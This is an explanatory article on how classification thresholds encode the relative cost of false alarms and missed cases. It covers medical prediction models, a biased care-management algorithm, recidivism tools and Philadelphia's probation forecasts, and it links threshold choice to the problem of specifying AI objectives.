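# How medical and legal classifiers weigh false alarms against missed cases, and what this teaches about setting AI objectives

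## How a threshold expresses the relative cost of two errors

A binary classifier sorts cases into two groups. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who may have cancer or sepsis, and courts use them to rate how likely a defendant is to offend again before trial. In most of these systems, a statistical model turns the facts of a case into a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system flags the case as high risk or as needing a further test. Logistic regression, random forests and deep learning all produce such scores, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025).

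A false positive, or false alarm, is a case that the system flags although the disease is absent or the outcome never occurs. A false negative, or miss, is a case that it leaves unflagged although the disease is present or the outcome occurs. Practical models never completely separate cases with the disease or outcome from those without it, so lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on how bad each error is. The cost ratio expresses that judgement as the number of false positives considered as bad as one false negative. At 10:1, one miss is considered as bad as ten false alarms.

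The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. A doctor looking at an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. A model's sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% on the same patients lowered the model's sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its specificity from 61% to 90%.

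Calibration, by contrast, is a property of the scores themselves. Scores are calibrated when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability turn out positive.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that a false positive costs C_FP and that a false negative costs C_FN. The units need not be money; time lost or the severity of an illness will do. Take a case with probability p of being positive. Leaving it unflagged is a mistake only if it is positive, so the expected cost of not flagging is p × C_FN. Flagging is a mistake only if it is negative, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice once the expected cost of not flagging is at least as large:

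p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) ≥ C_FP. Dividing by the bracket leaves p alone on the left and the threshold, t, on the right:

**t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If R is the cost ratio, C_FN divided by C_FP, the formula simplifies to t = 1 / (1 + R). Solving for R gives R = (1 − t) / t, so anyone who knows the threshold of a calibrated system can calculate the cost ratio at which that threshold would be the right one.

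| Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 4:1 | 20% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% |
| 19:1 | 5% |

The more a miss matters, the less evidence it should take to raise a flag. Millard and colleagues give the example of statins, whose harms are small enough that a doctor might reasonably offer them to patients with a fairly low risk of heart disease, whereas major surgery requires a much higher risk. The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it. When a disease is rare, most people have a low probability of having it.

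Correct decisions often do some harm too, so the general formula counts only the harm each error adds. It replaces C_FP with C_FP − C_TN, the extra harm of flagging a healthy person rather than leaving that person alone, and C_FN with C_FN − C_TP, the extra harm of missing a sick person rather than catching the disease. For ovarian tumours, Wynants and colleagues estimate that 95% of patients die or suffer severe illness after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected cancer, 5% after needless surgery and 0% after a correct all-clear. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which treats a miss as 16 times as bad as a false positive. Ignoring the harm to patients whose cancer is detected would have given a ratio of 19:1 and a threshold of 5%. The researchers warn that reliable figures are rare and may not carry over to another health system. Where waiting lists are long, for instance,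 a false positive also delays somebody else's treatment.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In an example from the computer scientist Charles Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent credit card purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the price, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it reaches just under 4%. A single threshold would be wrong for most purchases. The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient's age and other illnesses change how much harm a treatment does.

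### One model, two thresholds

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 people a 30% risk, 300 an 8% risk and 600 a 1% risk. These groups contain 30, 24 and 6 true cases, for a total of 60 and a base rate of 6%.

A 20% threshold flags only the first group, which gives 30 true positives, 70 false positives and 30 missed cases. A 5% threshold also flags the 8% group, which cuts the misses to 6 but raises the false positives to 346. We can compare the two thresholds by giving each false positive a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 4 or 19.

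| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total cost at 4:1 | Total cost at 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 30 | 190 | 640 |
| 5% | 346 | 6 | 370 | 460 |

For the same model, the 20% threshold is clearly better if a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 5% threshold is clearly better if it is 19 times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% raises sensitivity from 50% to 90% but reduces the positive predictive value from 30% to 13.5%, and neither figure is enough to determine which threshold to prefer.

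The disagreement is only about the 300 people in the middle group. Flagging them adds 276 false alarms and prevents 24 misses, which is 11.5 false alarms for each miss avoided, so it is justified only if the cost ratio is above 11.5:1. The cost ratio is easy to confuse with the error-count ratio, which is the number of false alarms for each miss. Here the error-count ratio is about 2:1 at the higher threshold and 58:1 at the lower one. It depends on how many people fall in each group, so it can't be used to work out the cost ratios that the thresholds suit, which are 4:1 and 19:1.

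This reasoning holds only if the model is calibrated. If the model overstated risk and gave the middle group 25% instead of 8%, a hospital that had set a 20% threshold because it believed in a 4:1 ratio would flag all 300. It would be acting as if it held a ratio above 11.5:1, even though its threshold was still 20%. Milder miscalibration appears in real data. In the ADNEX patients, the threshold with the fewest total errors was 31%, whereas for calibrated scores it should be near 50%. The sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report imply that roughly six in ten of the patients scored between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the scores in that range were too low.

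If a model's scores are well calibrated, a hospital can keep the model and move only the threshold when missed cases become more or less serious relative to false alarms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this property "immensely useful". The calibration has to hold across the range of scores, though, because calibration around one threshold doesn't help in choosing another.

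### Where the rule came from

Versions of the formula appeared separately in law, medicine and computer science. The law professor John Kaplan published one for verdicts in 1968. Under his formula, as presented in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + D_g/D_i), where D_g is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and D_i the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same as t = 1 / (1 + R), with conviction as the flag. In law, unlike in medicine, the false alarm is usually the worse error. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) works through a case in which a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal and gets a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. That is a cost ratio of 1:10 in the notation used here, whereas a ratio of 10:1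 gives a threshold of 9.1%. Kaplan's critics, including Laurence Tribe, objected that he counted only the mistakes, when a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value. The general formula can include that difference if someone assigns numbers to it.

In medicine the rule goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who in 1975 asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. They defined the benefit, B, as the gain from treating a sick patient and the harm, H, as the loss from treating a healthy one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the result as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B/H is the cost ratio. Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds.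 The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the test is worth its risks.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard statement of the threshold rule in machine learning. Elkan showed that a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, can be reduced to a single number for making decisions, and that it can be right to act as if the less probable answer were true. Elkan also identified a mistake in the costs supplied with a widely used set of German loan data. These were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The 1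 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline. This mistake makes any total of the bank's losses wrong, but it happens not to change the threshold, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way, because the rule uses only the difference between the costs of refusing and lending for each type of applicant.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors rarely applied the 1975 model, because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones they used. In an earlier survey, *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six written cases of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the formula predicts. Yet a model that combined calculation with anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the researchers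 had told them what threshold the calculation recommended. The survey was small and used hypothetical patients, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the details. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, searched the later literature and concluded that thresholds in practice have generally not been based on Pauker and Kassirer's result.

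### Whose ratio

Alignment research studies how to make an AI system do what people want when the system can only work from what its designers specified. Setting a threshold is a very small instance of that problem. Engineers give a classifier a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, and train or tune the model to keep the total low. Suppose they weight missed cases against false alarms at 4:1, but the patients, if asked, would have said 19:1. In the 1,000-person example, the system then leaves the 24 true cases in the middle group unflagged. A test against its own loss function would find no fault, but by the patients' weighting the total cost is 640, when flagging that group would have brought it down to 460. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues more generally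 that nobody can list every goal and exception and weight them all correctly. A classifier's weighting is a single number, which makes a mismatch much easier to see, but somebody still has to choose that number, and the people who might choose it disagree. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe a 14-year-old boy, short but not clearly ill, who might take growth hormone. The boy may think even two centimetres worth the injections, while his doctor or insurer may not, so they could agree on every probability and still want different thresholds.

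Thresholds in use come from three kinds of source. One is elicitation, in which someone asks people how they weigh the two errors and derives a threshold from their answers. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a similar approach in the PREDICT programme, which shows a clinical team the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several thresholds and lets the team choose. Workload also affects the choice, so the chosen threshold does not reflect only how the team weighs the two errors.

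A regulated threshold is set by a statute, an agency or a professional guideline. For example, American guidance on breast cancer recommends some form of preventive treatment once a healthy woman's five-year risk reaches 1.7%. If the risk estimates are calibrated, this threshold implies that missing a case is about 58 times as bad as treating a woman unnecessarily. Dominitz and Manski looked for the reasoning behind the threshold in the guideline's documentation and found none.

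A default threshold, such as the familiar 50% cut-off, comes with the software, the vendor's product or a habitual statistic, and nobody chose it for the use at hand. Picking the threshold with the highest accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) has a similar effect, because accuracy counts both errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. Among the 1,000 people, a 50% threshold flags nobody and misses all 60 cases, yet its accuracy is 94%, compared with 90% for the 20% threshold and 65% for the 5% threshold.

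## Deciding what is predicted and which mistakes count

A cost ratio has no meaning until the designers decide which outcome makes a case positive, what happens to people who are flagged, and which consequences count. Each of these choices can change who ought to be flagged, even if the ratio stays the same.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total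 medical spending in the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

The scores were well calibrated as forecasts of spending for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers say likely reasons for the lower spending include barriers to care, even among the insured, as well as mistrust and discrimination.

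A patient may be seriously ill but rarely see a doctor and cost little. Leaving this patient unflagged is correct if the outcome being predicted is high spending, but a miss if it is illness. Giving misses more weight relative to false alarms wouldn't solve the problem, because a lower threshold flags more people in the same order, and this patient would still rank behind healthier people who spend more.

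To see how much the outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way except for the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. They then looked, in data held back from training, at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
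|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first label and the last. An ordinary check of predictive performance would have revealed little of this difference.

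Doctors made the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Spending was a defensible choice because the programme exists partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and most of the industry used the same label. The alternative, a simple count of conditions, also has faults, since it gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure.

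### Arrest, charge or conviction

Tools that predict reoffending have a harder version of this problem, because nobody has a record of all crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) describes law enforcement as a funnel. Police learn of only some offences, through reports or their own patrols. An officer may then arrest the offender, issue a fine or give a warning. Only some arrests lead to charges, and fewer still lead to conviction and then prison. Designers have to choose which of these stages to use as the measure of crime.

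Definitions of recidivism differ. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the American justice system, defines it as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). In a study of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia uses to assess prisoners, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) counts crimes committed within five years of release for which the person re-enters prison. If a tool flags someone whom the police arrest for shoplifting within two years but never charge, the flag is correct under the COMPAS definition but a false alarm under the one in the Catalan study.

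The choice of outcome also changes the base rate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) reports that 71% of released prisoners were arrested within five years, while 46% returned to prison. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second covers only 21 states and includes people imprisoned for breaking the terms of parole or probation (report summary, reproduced by LexBlog, 2021). Taken at face value, they imply that a tool that flagged 100 such prisoners at random would raise about 29 false alarms if the outcome is arrest and about 54 if it is return to prison.

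A later stage of the funnel isn't automatically a better measure. Counting convictions instead of arrests leaves out innocent people who were arrested, but also guilty people who weren't convicted for lack of evidence. The National Reentry Resource Center's *Racial Equity Considerations When Using Recidivism as a Core Outcome* notes that recidivism measures don't account for heavier policing in poor neighbourhoods, and that racial disparities may differ by type of crime and by stage. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the risk of rearrest differs from the risk of reoffending even for violent crime, so restricting the outcome to violent crime doesn't fully solve the problem. Asking people about their own offending bypasses the police, but *Recidivism* (2026), from John Jay REC, a criminal justice research centre in New York, warns that self-reports also contain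 errors.

Designers often choose what to predict based on the data they have. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the risk of violent crime from the likelihood of rearrest, because no data on reoffending exist. If officials agree on a 10:1 cost ratio with a violent attack in mind, but the model predicts any arrest, the system will apply that ratio to shoplifting too.

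### What happens after a flag

The harm of a false positive depends on what people do about it. A needless phone call wastes a few minutes, while needless surgery or jail can do lasting damage. A milder action therefore warrants a lower threshold, as with statins and surgery. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used the same score for two actions. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, but for those above the 55th it only asked doctors to consider whether the patients would benefit.

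A true positive, in turn, is worth something only if the action helps. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, 1 / (1 + B/H), makes this easier to see once we multiply the top and bottom by H:

**t = H / (H + B) = harm / (harm + benefit)**

A disease's severity affects the threshold only through the benefit, B, which includes only the damage that the action prevents.

Suppose that a complication reduces a patient's health by 100 units if nobody intervenes, and that everyone who receives the intervention loses 5 units. If the intervention prevents 80% of the damage, the net gain for a true case is 80 − 5 = 75. The threshold for intervening is then 5 / (5 + 75), or about 6%, and a missed case counts 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the complication is just as harmful but the intervention prevents only 20% of the damage, the net gain is 20 − 5 = 15. The threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%,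 and a missed case counts only 3 times as much as a false alarm.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the strong intervention justifies flagging both the 100 people at 30% risk and the 300 at 8%. The weak one justifies flagging only the first 100. Giving it to the other 300 would cost 1,500 units and save only 480, or 20 for each of the 24 true cases. An intervention that prevented just 5% of the damage would raise the threshold to 100%, so even a perfect model would bring no net benefit.

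Choosing an action usually requires both a prediction and an estimate of what the action causes, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues pointed out in 2015. Care-management programmes have limited places, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the score's purpose as finding the patients who would benefit most. Health systems generally don't estimate that benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. But the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, so a patient whose large bills come from treatment that a nurse could not have prevented may have a very high score and little to gain.

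### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had to address this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

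A made-up example shows how the gap can distort a model's predictions. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Judges release 60 who make a good impression in court, and 6 of them offend. They jail the other 40, of whom 14 would have offended. The true risk is 20%, but a model trained on the released defendants would estimate it at 10%. With a detention threshold of 15%, the model would recommend releasing all 100. A calibration check on the released defendants would not reveal the error.

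The gap also means that the court can count its misses (the 6 released defendants who offended) but not its false alarms (the 26 people in jail who would not have offended). Anyone who judges the system by its recorded mistakes will therefore see only reasons to jail more people. In medicine, when only flagged patients get the definitive test, the misses are hidden instead.

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues made use of this. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) did the same with New York City's courts to correct for the missing outcomes, which made its predictions more accurate. Laqueur tested a parole algorithm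 partly on prisoners whom the board had turned down but who later left prison when their sentences ended, and estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests. Both approaches leave gaps, because even lenient judges jail some defendants, and a prisoner who leaves at the end of a sentence is older than at the parole hearing.

### Harms left out and harms lumped together

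When a judge releases someone whom the model rates as dangerous, the judge may have misjudged the risk or may care about something the model doesn't predict. Economists call this an omitted payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues give the examples of a judge who cares specifically about violent crime or about racial inequity. An algorithm's decisions could lead to less total crime than this judge's and still be worse by the judge's own standards.

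The researchers tested for both. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have cut their measure of crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the judges made real mistakes and weren't just trying to limit violent crime or racial disparities. But the judges may also have weighed things the researchers had no data on, such as what would happen to a defendant's children.

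A category can also hide the different harms it contains. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that American statistics on "public order" offences combine drunk driving, disorderly conduct and weapons violations. A label such as "serious offence" also combines different offences, on a smaller scale, and someone has to decide which ones to include, as Philadelphia's probation department did for its forecasts.

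Suppose that jailing a harmless person does 10 units of harm. Nine in ten offences in the category are minor, and preventing one brings a net benefit of 10 units. The other one in ten is grave, and preventing it brings a net benefit of 310 units. The average benefit is 40, so a single threshold for the category would be 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. Separate thresholds would be 50% for minor offences and about 3% for grave ones. Given these values, the single threshold wrongly jails a defendant with a 30% chance of a minor offence and wrongly releases one with a 10% chance of a grave offence.

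Designers can predict each harm separately or use more than two classes, as police in Durham, England, did with a three-class tool. But each extra class adds kinds of error that someone has to weigh, and serious offences are rare, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

### Whether a narrow outcome is easier to check

Despite these problems, the best argument for predicting a narrow, measurable outcome, rather than something broader like a doctor's overall judgement of need or a judge's sense of danger, is that outsiders can check it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they knew exactly what the algorithm predicted and could compare it with patients' medical records. They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions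 than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the kind of model, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The check worked because the hospital had a second measure of illness that didn't depend on spending. Criminal justice agencies rarely have a similarly independent measure of crime. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, observe that most research on racial bias in these tools treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. If a tool predicts arrests accurately for every group, it will pass a test based on arrests even if the police arrest some groups more readily for the same conduct. The health algorithm looked fair for the same reason when researchers compared its scores with spending.

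## Asking an agency for its ratio

*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that most justice agencies take no explicit position on whether false positives or false negatives are worse, let alone by how much. It cites validation reports for two tools that courts and probation officers use with young offenders. One report never mentions either error, and the other gives a general measure of accuracy without separating the two. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, point out that an algorithm will trade one error against the other even if officials never state a preference, and that the trade may be far from what they want.

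Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department is a useful exception. Its leaders gave researchers a ratio, saw the results of using it, and then changed it.

### From ten to 2.6

The department used to supervise most people the same way, with a 10- to 15-minute meeting once a month. Its leaders wanted to spend more time on the people most likely to commit violence and less on everyone else, so they approached the University of Pennsylvania in 2005. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the three successive models the department put into use from 2009.

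Each model used facts such as a person's age, home zip code and criminal record to forecast one of three outcomes for the next two years. "High risk" meant a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. "Moderate risk" meant only lesser offences, and "low risk" meant none. The forecast determined which division supervised the person, and officers in the high-risk division had the smallest caseloads. If "high risk" counts as the flag, a false alarm is someone who gets close supervision but doesn't go on to commit a serious offence, and a miss is someone who gets lighter supervision and does commit one.

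The researchers asked the department's leaders how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, and they answered ten times worse. The model built on that answer flagged far more people than the department could supervise.

A cost ratio of 10:1 implies a threshold of 9.1%. In the data behind the third model, 9.7% of cases led to a serious offence. A model with no information about individuals would give everyone a 9.7% risk and so flag everyone. A real model separates people better, but at 10:1 it should still flag anyone of average risk.

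The leaders then spent weeks studying caseloads and staffing, and concluded that the high-risk division could take at most about 15% of cases. The researchers tried other ratios until the number of cases flagged fit that limit. By their own conservative count, they discarded at least 30 models over the whole project. Barnes and Hyatt give the final cost ratio as about 2.6. The National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that funded the work, repeated this figure in an article and described it as the department's decision about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

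### How the cap shaped the definition of serious crime

The 15% cap also limited what the model could predict. The flagged group consists of true positives and false positives, while the people who actually commit serious offences are the true positives and the misses. Subtracting one group from the other removes the true positives:

**false positives − misses = people flagged − actual serious offenders**

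In the data for the third model, the department would have flagged 18,812 cases, and 11,580 cases led to a serious offence. The difference of 7,232 equals the 11,700 false alarms minus the 4,468 misses. False alarms can outnumber misses only if the department flags more cases than lead to a serious offence.

The leaders insisted that false alarms should outnumber misses. With flags capped at 15%, the definition of a serious offender therefore had to cover well under 15% of cases. Barnes and Hyatt explain that this ruled out a five-year forecast. In their follow-up of people who began probation in 2001, 36% of those the third model rated high risk committed a serious offence within five years, as did 20% of those it rated moderate and 10% of those it rated low. Together they made up 16% or 17% of all cases, which is above the 15% limit. Counting burglary and simple assault as serious offences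 would also have made the definition too broad.

These choices determined who counted as a false alarm. Among the 2001 cases that the model rated high risk, 21% led to a serious offence within two years and nearly 45% did within eight, so some of the false alarms were people who committed a serious offence after the two-year cutoff. Of the 11,700 false alarms in the third model's own data, 4,553 were people who did offend within two years, but less seriously.

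The leaders insisted on more false alarms than misses because they considered a miss much worse, but the second doesn't imply the first. If 20% of people are going to commit a serious offence and the department has room for 15%, misses will outnumber false alarms however bad the department considers a miss. The leaders' argument was therefore not a good reason for a two-year forecast, though there may have been others, such as the need for recent data.

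### One name for two numbers

The figure of 2.6 has a similar problem. Barnes and Hyatt calculated it by dividing 11,700 false positives by 4,468 misses, so it is an error-count ratio, although they call it a cost ratio. The full counts are:

| | Serious offence | No serious offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 |
| Not flagged | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 |

These counts do say something about costs, if we assume that the department flagged everyone above a single level of risk and nobody below it. The average risk in the flagged group was 7,112 / 18,812, or 37.8%, so the threshold can't have been higher than that. The average risk among the rest was 4,468 / 101,123, or 4.4%, so it can't have been lower than that. The formula R = (1 − t) / t then gives the range of cost ratios:

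- At a threshold of 37.8%, R = 11,700 / 7,112, or about 1.6.
- At a threshold of 4.4%, R = 96,655 / 4,468, or about 21.6.

Both 2.6 and the leaders' original 10 fall inside this range, so no one can tell from this table alone whether the leaders changed their answer.

The 2001 cases narrow the range, because the researchers had not used them to build any of the models. In those cases, the average risk was 20.9% among people rated high risk and 11.0% among those rated moderate. The threshold should lie between the two, which puts the cost ratio between 3.8:1 and 8.1:1. So the leaders probably moved down from 10:1, but not as far as 2.6:1. At 10:1, much of the moderate group would also have belonged in the high-risk group, and the two groups together made up 41% of cases.

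This estimate is rough because it assumes a single threshold. The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees that each vote for one of the three outcomes, and it picks the outcome with the most votes. Two people with the same chance of a serious offence can therefore end up in different groups. The model also did much worse on the 2001 cases, catching 35% of serious offenders instead of 61%. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the two samples may have differed. Another possible reason is that many people in the original data had several probation cases, so a case held back for testing could belong to someone whose other cases had helped to build the model.

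The error-count ratio for the 2001 cases was 2.0 instead of 2.6, although the model, the department and people's opinions about the two kinds of error had not changed.

A made-up example shows how much the two ratios can differ. Two agencies each assess 1,000 people, of whom 100 are true cases. Both believe a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so both use a threshold of 25%. The first agency's weak model gives 200 people a 30% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk. The second agency's strong model gives 100 people a 90% risk and the other 900 a risk of about 1%.

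| | People flagged | False positives | Misses | Error-count ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 200 | 140 | 40 | 3.5 | 3:1 |
| Strong model | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3:1 |

The second agency makes equal numbers of the two errors because it has a better model, so the error-count ratio doesn't show that the agency considers them equally bad.

Under a cap like Philadelphia's, a better model has the opposite effect. The size of the flagged group fixes the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of misses, so as both fall, the ratio of false alarms to misses rises. To make ten false alarms for every miss while flagging only 15% of cases, the third model would have had to flag about 94% of serious offenders. If the researchers treated the leaders' ten-to-one ratio as a target for the error counts, as their report suggests, no realistic model could have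 met it within the cap.

### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

Lawyers have confused the same two ratios for much longer. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many later writers wrongly took this to mean that a jury should convict only if at least 91% sure of guilt. DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% standard can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty.

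Suppose the evidence against 900 defendants makes each of them 95% likely to be guilty, while another 100 are each 5% likely to be guilty. A court that applies the 91% standard perfectly convicts the 900, including 45 innocent people, and acquits the 100, including 5 guilty ones. It makes nine wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal, nearly the reverse of the ratio Blackstone wanted. Yet if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, every verdict was right given the evidence. DeKay concludes that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not using a threshold.

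In a 1970 opinion, Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court argued that the standard of proof should reflect how bad society considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals to be. He claimed only that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, which is true. DeKay defends him against critics who read his argument as a promise that wrongful acquittals would greatly outnumber wrongful convictions.

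The older reading survives in modified form in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*. Pi, Parisi and Luppi collected Blackstone-like statements from courts in all fifty states and proposed calculating standards of proof from them, treating each statement as a judge's estimate of the values in the formula. This works if the judge meant how bad the errors are. If the judge meant how often each error should happen, as Blackstone's words literally suggest, the statement doesn't determine a standard of proof.

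The Philadelphia researchers were right to ask how much worse it is to miss a serious offender than to supervise someone else too closely. That question is about how bad each error is, but they later mistakenly used the error counts to judge whether the model matched the answer.

### Forecasting murder

An earlier model for the same department shows the effect of that check more clearly. In 2009, a team led by Richard Berk, the statistician whose methods Barnes and Hyatt used, published a forecast of which people on probation or parole would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Department officials again said that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms didn't trouble them much, because these would mostly mean extra supervision and services for people who might well need them. The officials weren't attached to the exact number either, since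 they raised no misgivings about the results for ratios between 7:1 and 12:1.

This time the ratio didn't overwhelm the department with flagged cases. Only 1.1% of cases led to such a charge, so a threshold of 9.1% was more than eight times the average risk. The model flagged 1,901 of the 30,000 cases used to build it, of which 137 were true positives and 1,764 were false alarms. It missed another 185 people. That is 9.5 false alarms for each miss, which the team considered close to the ratio the officials had requested.

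The medical statistician Paul Seed objected. Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, pointed out that having ten times as many false alarms as misses doesn't mean that the model applied a 10:1 cost ratio. The people it flagged had an average risk of 7.2%, when the officials' ratio called for at least 9.1%. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, Seed compared the model with a policy of flagging nobody:

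| | Cost with the model | Cost of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 cases used to build the model | 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614 | 10 × 322 = 3,220 |
| 33,190 new cases | 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173 | 10 × 348 = 3,480 |

The department would have done better to ignore the model, given how the officials weighted misses against false alarms. Using the model would have been as good as ignoring it only if a miss were about 13 times as bad as a false alarm in the first set of cases, or 15 times in the second.

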